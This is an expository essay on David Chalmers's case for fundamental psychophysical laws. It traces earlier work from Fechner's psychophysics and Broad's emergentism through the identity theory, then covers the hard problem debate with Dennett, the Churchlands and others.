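# Chalmers's case for new fundamental laws in a science of consciousness

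## Laws linking mind and body before 1995

David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher of mind, argued in 1995 that a science of consciousness needs basic laws of its own. On his view, a complete account of the brain would explain everything a person does and says, but not why the person has any experience while doing it. To explain experience, he proposed fundamental laws that connect it with physical processes, much as physics has fundamental laws of motion and charge. Neuroscience and psychology would be as involved as philosophy in finding them. Most elements of his proposal were older. Psychologists had looked for laws between the physical and the mental since the middle of the nineteenth century, and philosophers had argued since at least the 1920s about whether such laws could be basic.

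### Experience, function and reduction

"Experience" has a narrow meaning in this debate. Chalmers (2002) gives the usual explanation in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*. There is something it is like to be a conscious being, and its conscious mental states are the ones that feel some way to it. Examples include seeing a vivid green and thinking that one is late. Philosophers also call this phenomenal consciousness, because "conscious" can also mean being awake or being able to report what one has seen, among other things.

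Being able to report something and being able to tell two colours apart are both functions, meaning causal jobs that a system performs. Scientists explain a function by describing the mechanism that performs it. For colour discrimination, this is the neural or computational process that produces different responses to different lights. Scientists have not yet found all of these mechanisms, but it is clear what would count as finding one.

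Genetics is the standard example of a successful reductive explanation. In *How Can We Construct a Science of Consciousness?*, Chalmers (2004) says that biologists wanted to know how organisms transmit characteristics to their offspring, which is a question about a function, and that James Watson and Francis Crick found a molecule that could perform it. The two strands of DNA separate, and each serves as the template for a new partner. Once biologists had worked out the details, there was no further question of why this copying should be accompanied by heredity. The explanation is reductive because lower-level facts explain heredity completely, with no need to add a basic law of heredity. A reductive explanation does not require the phenomenon to always take the same physical form. Digestion could work differently in different animals, and physiology could explain it in each.

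### Weber, Fechner and the measurement of sensation

The search for laws of sensation began in the first half of the nineteenth century, when the German physician Ernst Heinrich Weber asked people to compare pairs of weights and pairs of lines. He found that the smallest difference they could notice grew with the weight or length being compared. This relationship is now called Weber's law and is written ΔI = cI, where I is the intensity of the stimulus, ΔI is the just-noticeable difference and c is a constant. If c were one twentieth, someone holding 100 grams would notice an extra 5 grams, while someone holding 1,000 grams would need an extra 50.

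Dzhafarov and Colonius describe this as an empirical generalisation, and contrast it with the ambition of Gustav Fechner, who wanted a mathematical theory built on postulated laws, like physics. Fechner, in *Elements of Psychophysics* (1860), combined Weber's law with the assumption that very small changes in sensation are proportional to the small changes in stimulus that produce them. Together they give

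dS = k dI/I

where S is the strength of the sensation and k depends on the choice of units. Fechner then summed these small increments, starting from the threshold I₀, the weakest stimulus that produces any sensation at all. The result is

S = k log(I/I₀)

With k set to 1 and logarithms to base 10, a stimulus ten times the threshold gives a sensation of strength 1, a hundred times gives 2, and a thousand times gives 3. The curve flattens as the stimulus grows. In Fechner's own figures, adding 10 units to a stimulus of 10 raises the logarithm from 1 to 1.3010, but adding 10 units to a stimulus of 1,000 raises it only from 3 to 3.0043.

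The encyclopedia entry *Fechner, Gustav Theodor* explains that Fechner measured a sensation by counting the just-noticeable steps between it and the threshold. If c is one twentieth, about 47 steps lead from the threshold to ten times the threshold, and another 47 lead from there to a hundred times. Fechner made the large assumption that each step adds the same amount of sensation. But Weber's subjects had only said which weight seemed heavier, and their answers show only how well people can tell stimuli apart. Sensation might instead grow in proportion to the stimulus, with people noticing a difference only when one sensation exceeds the other by a twentieth. Subjects would then give the same answers, even though sensation would not grow logarithmically.

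Wilhelm Wundt, who founded one of the first psychology laboratories, held roughly this second view and treated Weber's law as a law of judgement. The question is still open. Penconek (2025), in *Weber's Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition*, simulated a network of 1,000 very simple neurons containing two pools of 100. Each pool received input in direct proportion to one of two stimuli, and the pools competed, under inhibition shared by the whole network, until one fired strongly enough to count as a decision. Weber's law held approximately for hard comparisons, although nothing in the circuit takes the logarithm of the stimulus. The simulation shows that a choice mechanism could produce the law, but it does not rule out that experience also grows logarithmically, because nothing in the model represents experience.

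The law is also only approximate. For faint lights, people need a proportionally larger change than the law predicts, and Penconek's model does not reproduce the size of this deviation. For pure tones, the fraction falls steadily as the tone gets louder. A formula fitted to one set of experiments gives a smallest noticeable change of about 43 per cent at 5 decibels above threshold and about 12 per cent at 80.

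Fechner knew that his logarithmic law had exceptions, and he traced them to the way a stimulus produces a sensation. The stimulus sets off processes in the body, and the sensation depends on those processes. Fechner called the study of how sensation depends on the stimulus "outer psychophysics", and the study of how sensation depends on the bodily process immediately underlying it "inner psychophysics". All the measurements above belong to outer psychophysics. Nobody could record the underlying process in 1860, but Fechner expected the logarithmic law to hold without limit between that process and sensation. He attributed the exceptions to the earlier stage, where a stimulus under abnormal conditions fails to arouse inner activity in proportion to its strength. He thought the inner law would prove as fundamental for mind and body as gravity is for the planets, though he admitted that these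 were for the present "merely opinions and expectations".

Fechner's inner law is the kind of law Chalmers later asked for. Fechner also regarded mind and matter as two manifestations of one reality, though according to *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology*, historians disagree about how far that conviction drove his experiments. The outer measurements give the inner law rather weak support. If Wundt was right, the logarithmic pattern comes from the act of comparing, so we can't assume that an inner law of sensation would share it.

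### Broad's archangel

Fechner assumed that laws between body and sensation exist and tried to discover their form. The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad asked whether they could follow from the rest of science. In *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, Broad (1925) begins with wholes and their parts. Someone who has never seen a clock can predict how it will behave from a description of its springs and wheels and a knowledge of mechanics. But as far as anyone then knew, studying silver and chlorine, separately or in other compounds, would never reveal the properties of silver chloride, so a chemist had to examine a sample. Broad called a property of a whole emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of the parts in isolation or in other combinations. He called a law stating that wholes of a certain make-up have such a property a trans-ordinal law. Broad saw nothing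 unscientific about these laws. Researchers have to observe an instance before they can discover one, but they can then use it for prediction and control like any other law.

Broad then supposed, for the sake of argument, that chemistry contains no emergence, and imagined a "mathematical archangel" with unlimited powers of calculation who could see atoms as easily as people see haystacks. The archangel could deduce that nitrogen and hydrogen combine to form ammonia, that the gas dissolves readily in water, and what it does to the lining of the nose and the olfactory nerves. But the archangel could not deduce what ammonia smells like, or that it smells at all, without being told or having smelled it. Broad concluded that there must be "trans-physical" laws, which connect arrangements of particles with qualities such as smells and colours, and that these laws are necessarily emergent.

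The argument rests on a difference between motion and colour. Anyone who understands space and motion can use direction and speed to describe a movement nobody has seen, but nobody could form the concept of sky-blue just by thinking about colour in general or about the other colours. So even a scientist who knew that some class of vibrations always goes with colour could not work out which vibration goes with sky-blue. It also follows, as Broad accepted, that there must be a great many basic laws, at least one for each irreducible kind of sensory quality.

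Physicists soon explained the chemical bond with quantum mechanics, which undermined Broad's chemical example. The damage to his argument is limited, because he had allowed that any apparent emergence within the physical world might reflect ignorance of microscopic structure or poor mathematics, and held that neither could explain the apparent emergence of smells. Chalmers points out a more serious weakness. Broad shows at most that nobody can derive knowledge of the smell from knowledge of the nose and brain, and hardly considers whether the smell might still be a physical process known in two different ways.

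### Bridge laws

In *The Structure of Science* (1961), the American philosopher of science Ernest Nagel gave the classic account of reduction between sciences. On his account, one theory reduces to another when its laws follow logically from the other's laws. If the two theories use different terms, the derivation needs an additional premise to connect them. For example, temperature appears in the gas laws but not in the mechanics of molecules, so a physicist deriving the gas laws needs a premise that links the temperature of a gas to the mean kinetic energy of its molecules. Philosophers came to call such premises bridge laws. Nagel allowed that a bridge law might be a statement of what a word means, a convention, or a fact that someone has to discover.

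Broad's archangel can deduce the smell of ammonia if it is given a bridge law stating that a certain kind of activity in the olfactory system goes with that smell. The deduction is valid, but it assumes the link that needed explaining. The link between temperature and molecular motion can be explained, because molecular motion does everything that temperature does, from expanding metals to melting ice. It is therefore reasonable to say that the temperature of a gas is the mean energy of its molecules. Philosophers in the 1950s disagreed about whether anything similar is true of smells. The form of the deduction does not settle the disagreement, because the same sentence can serve as a premise whether it states an identity or an extra law of nature.

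### Danglers and the identity theory

The Austrian-born philosopher Herbert Feigl thought that extra laws linking mind and body would be an embarrassment. In *The "Mental" and the "Physical"*, an essay that first appeared in 1958, Feigl (1967) calls them "nomological danglers" ("nomological" means having to do with laws). They would connect events that anyone can check, such as the firing of neurons, with events that only one person can ever observe directly. No instrument would register a difference if the experience were absent. No one could derive the laws from a future physics, however enriched, and nothing else in science would depend on them.

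Feigl also had a partial answer to Broad's archangel. Suppose that chemists could predict the structure of a future Paris perfume and its exact effects on the noses and brains of those who smell it. With enough correlations between brain states and known smells, they could work out where the perfume belonged among those smells, and so predict whether people would find it closer to Chanel No. 5 or to some other scent. But they could not become acquainted with a wholly new kind of quality in this way. If all human beings had been blind until some date, no earlier prediction could have given them the experience of colour. Feigl conceded less than Broad concluded, because lacking an experience is not obviously the same as lacking a fact about the world.

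The way to get rid of the danglers was to deny that there are two things for a law to connect. In *Is consciousness a brain process?*, Place (1956) proposed that consciousness is a process in the brain in the sense in which lightning is a motion of electric charges. He meant this as a scientific hypothesis rather than a claim about the meanings of words, since people talked about lightning for thousands of years without any notion of charge. Correlation alone would not establish the hypothesis, because the tides follow the phases of the moon but are not the moon. According to Place, scientific and everyday observations are of the same event when the scientific theory directly explains the everyday observation, as moving charges explain why an observer sees and reports a flash. By the same standard, neuroscientists would have to show how brain processes explain why people describe their experiences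 as they do.

Place thought that explaining experience as a brain process was much easier than it looks, once people give up a mistake he named the phenomenological fallacy. He argued that someone who reports a green after-image means that they are having the sort of experience people normally have when they look at a patch of green light, not that there is a green object on a screen inside their head. So a physiologist needs to find only a brain process like the one that green light normally causes, not anything green. Place asks an explanation to account for what people say about their experiences, and producing a report is a function. Someone who thinks that experience is something further will accept the account and still want the experience explained.

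J. J. C. Smart, Place's colleague in Australia, made the thesis stricter and argued more harshly against "nomological danglers." *Sensations and Brain Processes* (Smart, 1959) borrows Feigl's phrase but applies it to the sensations themselves rather than to the laws connecting them to the brain. Smart was willing to believe that physics would discover new ultimate laws, but he expected them to relate simple things, such as particles. An ultimate law that applied only to configurations of billions of neurons would be unlike anything known to science, and such laws, he wrote, "have a queer 'smell' to them." This objection counts against Broad's picture, which has a separate law for every kind of quality, but it has less force against a simple, general law. Smart himself described the passage as largely a confession of faith.

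Smart was most worried by an objection that he thought came from the philosopher Max Black. The objection is that even if a sensation and a brain process are the same event, people still pick out that event by how it feels, and how it feels looks like a non-physical property, so the danglers return as properties. Smart replied with what philosophers call the topic-neutral analysis. On this analysis, a person who reports a yellowish-orange after-image is saying roughly that something is going on in them which is like what goes on when they are awake, their eyes are open and there is an orange in good light in front of them. The words "something is going on" do not specify whether the something is physical, just as a speaker who has never heard of doctors can truly report that "someone is in the room" when that person is a doctor. The report therefore mentions no special mental property, and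 researchers can later discover that the something is a brain process.

The reply works only if people can notice that two inner events are alike without being able to say how, and Smart admitted that he was not sure they can. An opponent will say that the events are obviously alike in how they look or feel to the person having them. If so, the analysis has left out what it was meant to accommodate. Smart fell back on parsimony, because he thought no conceivable experiment could decide between materialism and epiphenomenalism, the doctrine that brain processes cause experiences which have no effects of their own. He compared the choice to the one between geology and the theory of Philip Gosse, a Victorian naturalist who held that God created the earth about 4000 BC complete with fossils. Gosse's theory also fits all the evidence, but it requires accepting millions of unexplained facts. The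 comparison favours the identity theory only if the identity is not itself another unexplained fact.

### The bat, the gap and the return to the laboratory

Thomas Nagel gave the worry its best-known form in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974). Bats find their way by sonar, a sense unlike any that humans have. Presumably there is something it is like to perceive the world that way, and a zoologist could know all about the bat's nervous system without knowing what it is like. Physicists explain lightning or heat by setting aside how these things appear to human senses and describing what is there for any observer. This makes sense when the appearance is only one way of getting at the object. But Nagel argued that in the case of experience, the appearance is the object, so setting it aside leaves out the very thing to be explained. He left open whether physicalism is true, but thought that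 nobody yet understood how it could be, much as an ancient Greek would not have understood the statement that matter is energy.

Joseph Levine drew a similarly limited conclusion in *Materialism and Qualia* (1983), which introduced the phrase "explanatory gap". He compared the statement that heat is the motion of molecules with the statement that pain is the firing of C-fibres (a type of nerve fibre, and philosophers' stock example). Anyone who understands the chemistry and physics can see why molecular motion does what heat does, and nothing more needs explaining. The firing of C-fibres might likewise explain what pain does, such as making people pull a hand away from a stove, but it does not explain why the firing feels the way pain does, or like anything at all. Levine considered this a gap in understanding, and held that the statement about pain might still be true. Concluding that experience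 is non-physical requires a further premise, which is the main subject of the disputes after 1995.

While philosophers worked on the gap, most experimenters avoided studying consciousness, still influenced by the behaviourists, who had restricted psychology to observable behaviour. That changed at the end of the 1980s. In 1988 the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that the brain has a "global workspace", which makes information available to many processes at once. In 1990 the neuroscientists Francis Crick and Christof Koch urged other researchers to look for the neural activity that goes with visual awareness, and suggested that it was neurons firing in synchrony at around 40 hertz.

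Research of this sort needs three kinds of principle to bridge the physical and the experiential. The first is a criterion for telling what a subject is experiencing, which a researcher needs before running an experiment. With people, the criterion is usually that a sincere report of a brighter light indicates an experience of a brighter light. Chalmers treats this as a background assumption that nobody can test directly. Experiments on monkeys require the further assumptions that monkeys are conscious and that they consciously see whatever they can use to guide voluntary action. The second kind is a regularity that the results may reveal once a criterion is in place, for example that reported brightness rises with the activity of some visual area. The third is a basic psychophysical law, which would hold for every conscious system and follow from nothing deeper, as Fechner hoped his inner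 law would. Experiments that all rely on verbal report will not show that verbal report is a good guide to experience, however many there are. Even a perfectly exact regularity between brain and experience would be equally compatible with Smart's view, which would treat it as an identity, and Broad's, which would treat it as a law.

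## The 1995 argument: explaining functions does not explain experience

Chalmers's *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* appeared in 1995, when Baars, Crick and Koch had only recently made consciousness a respectable subject for experiment again. Chalmers argued that neuroscientists could explain every function connected with consciousness, which he thought might take a century or two, and still not have explained why anyone has experiences while performing those functions. He did not try to show that the theories of Baars, Crick and Koch were false.

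### The easy problems and the hard problem

People use the word "consciousness" for many things, and Chalmers began by listing those he thought science could explain: the ability to discriminate, categorise and react to stimuli; the integration of information; the ability to report mental states; a system's access to its own internal states; the focus of attention; the deliberate control of behaviour; and the difference between being awake and being asleep. He called these the "easy problems" of consciousness because researchers need only find the mechanism behind each one.

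Someone who sees a red light can say so. To explain this ability, a researcher would trace how information about the light reaches the systems that retrieve it, put it into words and drive the muscles of speech. To explain wakefulness, a researcher would describe the processes that let a waking animal take in information and act on it. Once the mechanism is known, there is nothing more to explain, because being able to report one's states means having the capacity to produce such reports. Anyone who accepts the whole account of how people produce reports but says it leaves reportability unexplained has misunderstood the word.

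Chalmers then applied the same complaint to experience. Suppose a neuroscientist has explained exactly how the brain distinguishes wavelengths, combines the result with other information and produces the word "red". Someone might reply that this does not explain why the person experiences red. According to Chalmers, this complaint involves no misunderstanding, and the question it raises is the "hard problem". His argument depends on this difference between the two complaints, not on ignorance about the brain, since the neuroscientist in the example already knows everything relevant.

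Chalmers also allowed that experience might have an important function in cognition, and that work on some function might one day lead to the insight that explains experience. But that insight would be a discovery beyond the explanation of the function. We know in advance that finding the mechanism for reportability will be enough to explain it, and he thought that no function offers the same guarantee for experience.

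He also suggested that scientists reserve "consciousness" for experience and use "awareness" for the functions. In his view, many papers opened with the mystery of subjective feeling but ended with a theory of report or introspective access, leaving readers feeling like victims of a bait-and-switch.

### What oscillations and workspaces explain

The first of Chalmers's two test cases was the 40-hertz hypothesis, which concerned neurons in the cerebral cortex that fire rhythmically, about 35 to 75 times a second. One reason for taking the rhythm seriously was that it might explain binding, the process of combining separately represented features of an object. Different groups of neurons represent colour and shape, so someone looking at a red square and a green circle needs a way to track which colour goes with which shape. Crick and Koch suggested that the neurons representing "red" and "square"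 oscillate at the same frequency and in the same phase, which marks the two features as belonging to one object. They also suggested that the oscillations activate working memory, which keeps the combined information available for later use.

Chalmers supposed for the sake of argument that researchers could work out all the details of the theory. They would then have explained how the brain performs two functions, combining information about an object and storing it. The oscillations might even be the neural correlate of experience, although he wondered whether the brain also binds information that never becomes conscious. But the theory connects the oscillations with experience only through their role in binding and storage, and it does not explain why binding and storage should come with experience. Knowing the rhythm of the neurons would not supply that explanation, and the rhythm would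 be only a detail if someone found one.

Koch seems to have accepted this limit. Chalmers quotes a 1992 magazine interview in which Koch proposed forgetting about subjective feelings for the moment, because they "may not have a scientific solution". Koch wanted to study visual awareness, and gave the example of someone who looks at a cappuccino, can say what it is, and reaches out to take it.

Baars's theory describes how the mind is organised, and other researchers later looked for the neurons that might carry it out. In this theory, the mind contains many specialised processors that work without consciousness. When one of them has information that the others could use, it sends that information to a global workspace, which Chalmers compares to a communal blackboard. For example, a driver who notices a child near the road can brake, shout a warning, and describe the child an hour later,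 because the information has reached the systems responsible for each of these. The theory explains this global availability, along with several contrasts between conscious and unconscious processing.

Chalmers was willing to suppose that people experience whatever is in the workspace, but he pointed out that nothing in the theory explains why they do. A defender can say at most that people experience the information because it is globally available, which leaves open why global availability should give rise to experience. Chalmers thought the same criticism applied to almost every other cognitive or neuroscientific theory of the time.

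This is a weakness in the theories only if they are meant to explain experience. Chalmers called Baars's theory promising as an account of awareness, and in 2004 he said it might help in the search for neural correlates. The two criticisms also succeed or fail together, because both depend on the question of why some function should come with experience. If that question is confused, as Dennett and others replied, neither theory has left anything out.

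### The argument from structure and dynamics

Some scientists agreed that existing theories were not enough and proposed adding something new. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose suggested that the brain does things no algorithm could do, and others looked to chaos theory or quantum mechanics. Chalmers wrote of chaos theory that "from dynamics, one only gets more dynamics". He replied that Penrose's proposal, if correct, would explain how people reason about mathematics, and that quantum effects might explain how they make random choices or integrate information, but that these abilities are also functions.

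Chalmers turned this remark into a short argument in 2004, in a handbook for neuroscientists. He distinguished third-person data, which are about behaviour and brain processes, from first-person data, which are about a subject's experience. When someone listens to music, the third-person data include the sound, its effects on the ear and the auditory cortex, and anything the listener says or does. The first-person data include what it is like to hear the music. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

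1. All third-person data concern the structure and dynamics of physical systems.
2. Low-level structure and dynamics explain only high-level structure and dynamics.
3. An explanation of structure and dynamics is not enough to explain first-person data.
4. Therefore, nobody can explain first-person data wholly in terms of third-person data.

"Structure" means the arrangement of things in space and time, and more abstract patterns such as the range of values a quantity can have. "Dynamics" means how these arrangements change. Chalmers argued in 2002 that physics describes even mass and charge in this way, by giving their possible values and their effects on other things. The conclusion is about explanation, and it is compatible with a perfectly regular connection between brain processes and experiences. The claim that experience is not physical requires a further premise, as it does with Levine's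 gap.

Verbal reports are an awkward case for the claim that third-person data are only about structure and dynamics. If a patient says that the pain is getting worse, a microphone can record the sounds, and a physiologist can explain the tongue movements. But Chalmers also counts such reports as a way of gathering first-person data, because a listener who believes the patient learns something about the pain. The claim about structure and dynamics is plausible if the third-person data include the utterance but not the pain. This assumes that explaining what someone says about a pain is different from explaining the pain, which a critic like Dennett denies.

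Mărăşoiu (2020), in *The Structure and Dynamics Argument against Materialism Revisited*, objects to a similar premise, that all physical truths are purely structural, in a version of the argument that the philosopher Torin Alter defended in 2016. Mărăşoiu's counterexamples are truths about everyday objects rather than the objects of physics. How much they matter depends on whether such truths follow from physics. If they do, and they are not purely structural, then structure can explain something besides structure, and the argument fails at its second premise. If they do not, then physics leaves more than experience unexplained. Chalmers would probably reply that the only non-structural part of these truths is how the objects appear to people. He says this about water. He thinks someone could deduce everything about it from physics except perhaps how it looks and feels, and that this exception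 is the hard problem again.

Another objection, an argument by Daniel Stoljar and Melissa Ebbers that Roelofs discusses in *The Compatibility of the Structure-and-Dynamics Argument and Phenomenal Functionalism about Space*, concerns the meaning of "structure". Chalmers counts truths about space and time as structural, but elsewhere he defines spatial and temporal terms by their role in causing experiences of space and time. A structural truth could then imply something about experience by definition, and the premise that no truth about experience follows from structural truths would be trivially false. Roelofs argues that a small change to the premise avoids this result, and that the change is not ad hoc. In any case, the objection would not help a neuroscientist explain experience, because the link to experience comes from a definition rather than from anything the brain does.

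Chalmers agrees that complex systems can have properties that nobody would guess from a list of particles, but he holds that structure and dynamics explain only more structure and dynamics. A hurricane, for example, is nothing like an air molecule, but it is still a pattern of moving air, and a sufficiently powerful calculator could find that pattern in the movements of the molecules. He also gives a reason to expect this to hold generally. A physical description can imply that something is alive because the concept of life is a concept of certain functions, such as growth and reproduction, and the description implies that the thing performs them. He calls this a "conceptual hook" and argues that the concept of experience does not provide one.

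Opponents have tried to connect functions to experience through representation. Many philosophers hold that to have an experience is to represent the world in some way, and that science can explain representation functionally. Chalmers replies that "representation" has two meanings. A thermostat represents the temperature in that it responds to it appropriately. A mechanism explains this, but such representation need not involve experience. In the other sense, to represent something is to have an experience as of it, and a functional explanation of that is what is missing. He thinks the same ambiguity affects "perception" and "information". This is a good reply to an argument that switches between the two meanings, but it is less effective against someone who denies that the second adds anything to the first.

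Some materialists accept that nobody can now see how physical processes could explain experience, but expect that better physics or better concepts will make it clear. Chalmers calls this type-C materialism. He replies that relativity and quantum mechanics introduced only new structures and dynamics, so future physics would probably do the same. He takes more seriously the idea that matter has an inner nature that physics does not describe, but he counts this as a departure from ordinary materialism. Stoljar, in *Chalmers v Chalmers*, argues that Chalmers's dualism is inconsistent with the structuralism Chalmers defends in his theory of knowledge, and that the best response is to adopt type-C materialism. Stoljar describes the point as ad hominem, so a dualist who does not share Chalmers's theory of knowledge could avoid it.

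The argument depends mainly on the premise that explaining structure and dynamics is not enough to explain first-person data. Experience itself has structure. Orange looks more like red than like blue, for example, and the visual field has a shape. Chalmers conceded in 1995 that an account of how the visual system discriminates colours could arguably explain the pattern of similarities between colour experiences. But this would explain only how colour experiences are arranged, given that there are any. A camera with suitable software could sort colours into the same pattern, and most people would still think it a real question whether the camera experiences anything. Type-A materialists reply that there is no such question once we have specified enough functions beyond colour sorting.

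### Dennett's vitalist

*Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* (1997), Chalmers's reply to 26 commentaries on his original paper, uses the name "type-A materialism" for the view that once we have explained the functions, nothing about consciousness is left to explain. Some type-A materialists say experience does not exist. Others say it exists, but that the word "experience" refers to functions such as discrimination and report. Chalmers treats this as a difference in terminology, because both groups believe people have the functions and nothing further.

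Of the commentators, Daniel Dennett defended this view most openly. In *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness*, Dennett (1996) imagines a vitalist telling molecular biologists that reproduction, growth, metabolism and self-repair are the easy problems of life, and that the hard problem is life itself. The vitalist claims he can imagine something that does all these things and is not alive. Dennett answers that the vitalist can't imagine this, and that saying he can does not make it true. Chalmers would agree that the vitalist has made a conceptual mistake, so Dennett asks why it is not the same mistake to request an explanation of experience after the functions have been explained. He complains that Chalmers only repeats that it isn't.

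Dennett also explains how he thinks the mistake arises. Brain scientists used to treat vision as though the eyes sent a picture to a screen in the middle of the brain, where the work of understanding it could begin. Dennett imagines a neuroscientist named Crock who puts off the problem of perception until he has explained how the picture gets to the screen. Crock will never solve the problem this way, because analysis of the image begins in the retina, and once he has explained every stage of analysis, no separate problem of perception remains. Dennett thinks that scientists who set aside the felt qualities of experience make the same mistake, and that they ought to break these qualities down into functions from the start and distribute them through the model.

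According to Dennett, introspection supports this. He lists things that impress him about his own consciousness, including his delight in some things and dismay at others, his sinking feelings of foreboding, his inability to keep more than a few things in mind at once, and how a vivid memory of someone's death can move him to tears. He considers all of these to be functions or dispositions to perform them. He says that subtracting them leaves nothing except, in some people, "a weird conviction" that there is a residue with no power to delight, annoy or remind anyone of anything.

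This is a better argument than the comparison with vitalism, because anyone who wants to answer it must say what the residue is. It is hard to describe a pain without mentioning that one wants it to stop, that it interrupts one's thoughts, or that it resembles some other pain. Dennett's *Are we explaining consciousness yet?* (2001) applies the same idea to the global workspace. Dennett argues that global accessibility is consciousness, not its cause, and compares consciousness to fame. If millions of people know who someone is, there is no further question about why that recognition gives rise to fame. On this view, Chalmers's question about Baars's theory has no answer because it has a false presupposition.

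Chalmers replied to the comparison with life that real vitalists did not argue like the one Dennett imagined. They doubted that a merely physical system could grow, reproduce and adapt, and the doubt disappeared when biochemists found the mechanisms. They did not say that an organism might do all these things and still lack life. Chalmers later gave the example of Broad, who thought that mechanical explanations of living things would fail, but also held that to be alive is to behave in certain ways. The history supports Chalmers, but it doesn't fully answer Dennett, whose argument requires only that such a vitalist be possible. Dennett's point is that a question can seem to remain open when it doesn't, and what vitalists believed does not rule this out.

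Dennett claimed that subtracting the functions leaves nothing. Chalmers replied that feelings of foreboding and delight are not obviously just functions, and that Dennett's list leaves out the most obvious items, such as the visual field as it appears to the person who has it. He also borrowed an analogy from the philosopher Gregg Rosenberg. A colour has a hue, a saturation and a brightness. Taking away the hue may leave nothing of significance, but it doesn't follow that colour is nothing but hue. Similarly, experience might be impossible without certain functions and still be more than those functions. The analogy shows that Dennett's conclusion doesn't follow from the subtraction, though the conclusion could still be true.

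Dennett also objected to the proposal that experience is a basic feature of the world, like mass or charge. He wrote that physicists had independent evidence for introducing mass and charge, whereas the only evidence for Chalmers's basic feature is a belief in that feature. He compared the proposal to "cutism", the doctrine that cuteness must be a fundamental property because some things are just plain cute. Chalmers answered that scientists postulate charge to explain other things, whereas experience is itself one of the things that need explaining, not a postulate. He added that the evidence for space and time is itself spatial and temporal, yet nobody objects that it is circular.

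Chalmers admits that there would be "some justice" in the complaint that he has no argument for his starting point, because all his arguments assume that people are conscious in a sense that goes beyond functions. He thinks the burden of proof is on Dennett, since most people share the assumption (he mentions informal surveys, including one at Dennett's university) and Dennett himself calls the alternative counterintuitive. Surveys can show how many people share the assumption, but not whether it is true. In 2002 Chalmers said that the support for it comes from "a sort of observation" and not from argument. *Why are we still being hornswoggled* (2017) complains from the other side that nobody has given any argument that the supposed hard phenomenon exists. Both sides therefore agree that there is no such argument, but Chalmers thinks that having experiences makes one unnecessary, while Dennett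 thinks that introspection reveals only functions and a conviction that there is more.

### Patricia Churchland on drawing the line

In *The Hornswoggle Problem* (1996), the philosopher Patricia Churchland objects to the distinction between easy and hard problems. She asks what evidence there is that scientists could explain attention, memory, planning and the rest without understanding consciousness. She argues that being able to imagine this is not evidence. Crick had remarked that one could just as well imagine a gas that stays cold while its molecules move at high speed, and nobody treats that as an objection to the physics of heat.

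She also denies that the "easy" problems are known to be easier. A person's signature looks recognisably the same whether it is written with either hand, a foot, the mouth or a pen strapped to the shoulder, even though these use completely different muscles, some of which have never been trained for the task. Neuroscientists lacked the basic ideas, as well as the details, needed to explain how the brain represents a signature to make this possible. Churchland (1995), in *Can Neurobiology Teach us Anything about Consciousness?*, had already observed that nobody fully understood how people walk, climb trees or pole vault.

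It is also not always clear what counts as an experience. Pain in a foot hit by a falling brick clearly does. But the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe thought that people know the position of their limbs without feeling it, while Patricia Churchland thinks that clenched fingers do feel different from unclenched ones. It is just as unclear whether eye movements, or all thoughts, have a distinctive feeling. Anyone who considers only the clear cases will assume that the hard problem is better defined than it is.

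Medieval physicists drew a similar line at the moon. They thought they could explain motion below it, where heavy things fall and smoke rises to their natural places, but that the motions of the planets required something entirely different. Patricia Churchland thinks it is too early to rely on the easy/hard distinction, though she does not claim to know that it is equally mistaken. She suspects that its appeal comes from an argument from ignorance. If she hears a strange rapping in the woods at night and cannot identify it, she should not conclude that it comes from another world, because it might be a raccoon at the compost bin. In the same way, scientists who cannot see how the brain produces consciousness have learned only about the state of science, not about consciousness.

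Chalmers replied that his argument has no premise about what people do not know or cannot imagine. Scientists may know as little about how the brain combines the senses with movement as they do about consciousness, but they know that finding the mechanism would explain the combination. They do not know that finding a mechanism would explain experience. "Easy" is just a label, and some cases can be clear even if others are doubtful. He agreed that attention has an experiential side and said it therefore raises both an easy problem and a hard one.

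Patricia Churchland charges Chalmers with arguing from ignorance, but his argument would hold even if neuroscience were complete. She also objects that his distinction between functions and experience rules out by definition the theory that attention and short-term memory are crucial to consciousness. Chalmers can partly answer this by accepting that people experience only what they attend to, if experiments show it, and denying only that this would explain experience. But her example of the moon raises a difficulty that he does not remove. Medieval physicists were confident about what kinds of explanation were possible because they relied on concepts of weight and natural place that later physicists abandoned. Chalmers similarly relies on the present concept of experience. He responds that anyone who expects a conceptual revolution has conceded that the problem is very hard. That may be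 true, but a problem that is hard for that reason would not require new fundamental laws.

E. J. Lowe attacked the same division from the opposite side, arguing that none of the problems are easy. *There are no easy problems of consciousness* draws on Kant to argue that people's capacity for conceptual thought is inseparable from their capacity for experience. If so, a mechanism that produces the right words does not fully explain report, because a person who reports something also understands what they are saying. This challenges Chalmers's list of easy problems but not his main conclusion, because it adds to what functional explanation leaves out. Which problems count as easy was still a topic in June 2026, when a meeting in Bochum marked thirty years since Chalmers's book *The Conscious Mind*. The programme of Ruhr University Bochum's *The Conscious Mind at 30* (2026) included a talk by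 the philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin entitled "Easy Problems are Rare".

### Heat and light

Patricia Churchland also used the analogy with heat. Chalmers replied that molecular motion explains everything that heat does, but not why it feels hot. Physicists could reasonably leave the feeling of heat for a later science of the mind, but researchers in that science cannot leave it to another field.

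Paul Churchland developed the most detailed analogy in "The Rediscovery of Light" (1996). He imagined someone arguing, before physicists had established that light is electromagnetic radiation, that no physical theory could ever explain "luminescence". As Chalmers describes it, this person has a counterpart for each of the well-known arguments about experience. One appeals to light's visibility and the "visual point of view". Another concerns a blind woman who knows all the physics but still does not know about luminescence. It is modelled on Frank Jackson's story of Mary, who knows all the physical facts about colour vision but has never seen colours. In the last, the person conceives of a universe with the same electromagnetic waves in which everything is dark. These would all have been bad reasons to doubt that light is electromagnetic radiation, and Churchland suggests that the arguments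 about experience are no better.

Chalmers answered that all three arguments seem plausible because of the experience of seeing. The blind woman lacks that experience, and a universe with all the same radiation could be dark only in the sense that nobody in it has visual experiences. So if the electromagnetic theory seems to leave out anything, it is experience, which still needs explaining. If Churchland insists that by "luminescence" he means something other than experience or what light does, Chalmers says there was never any reason to believe in it.

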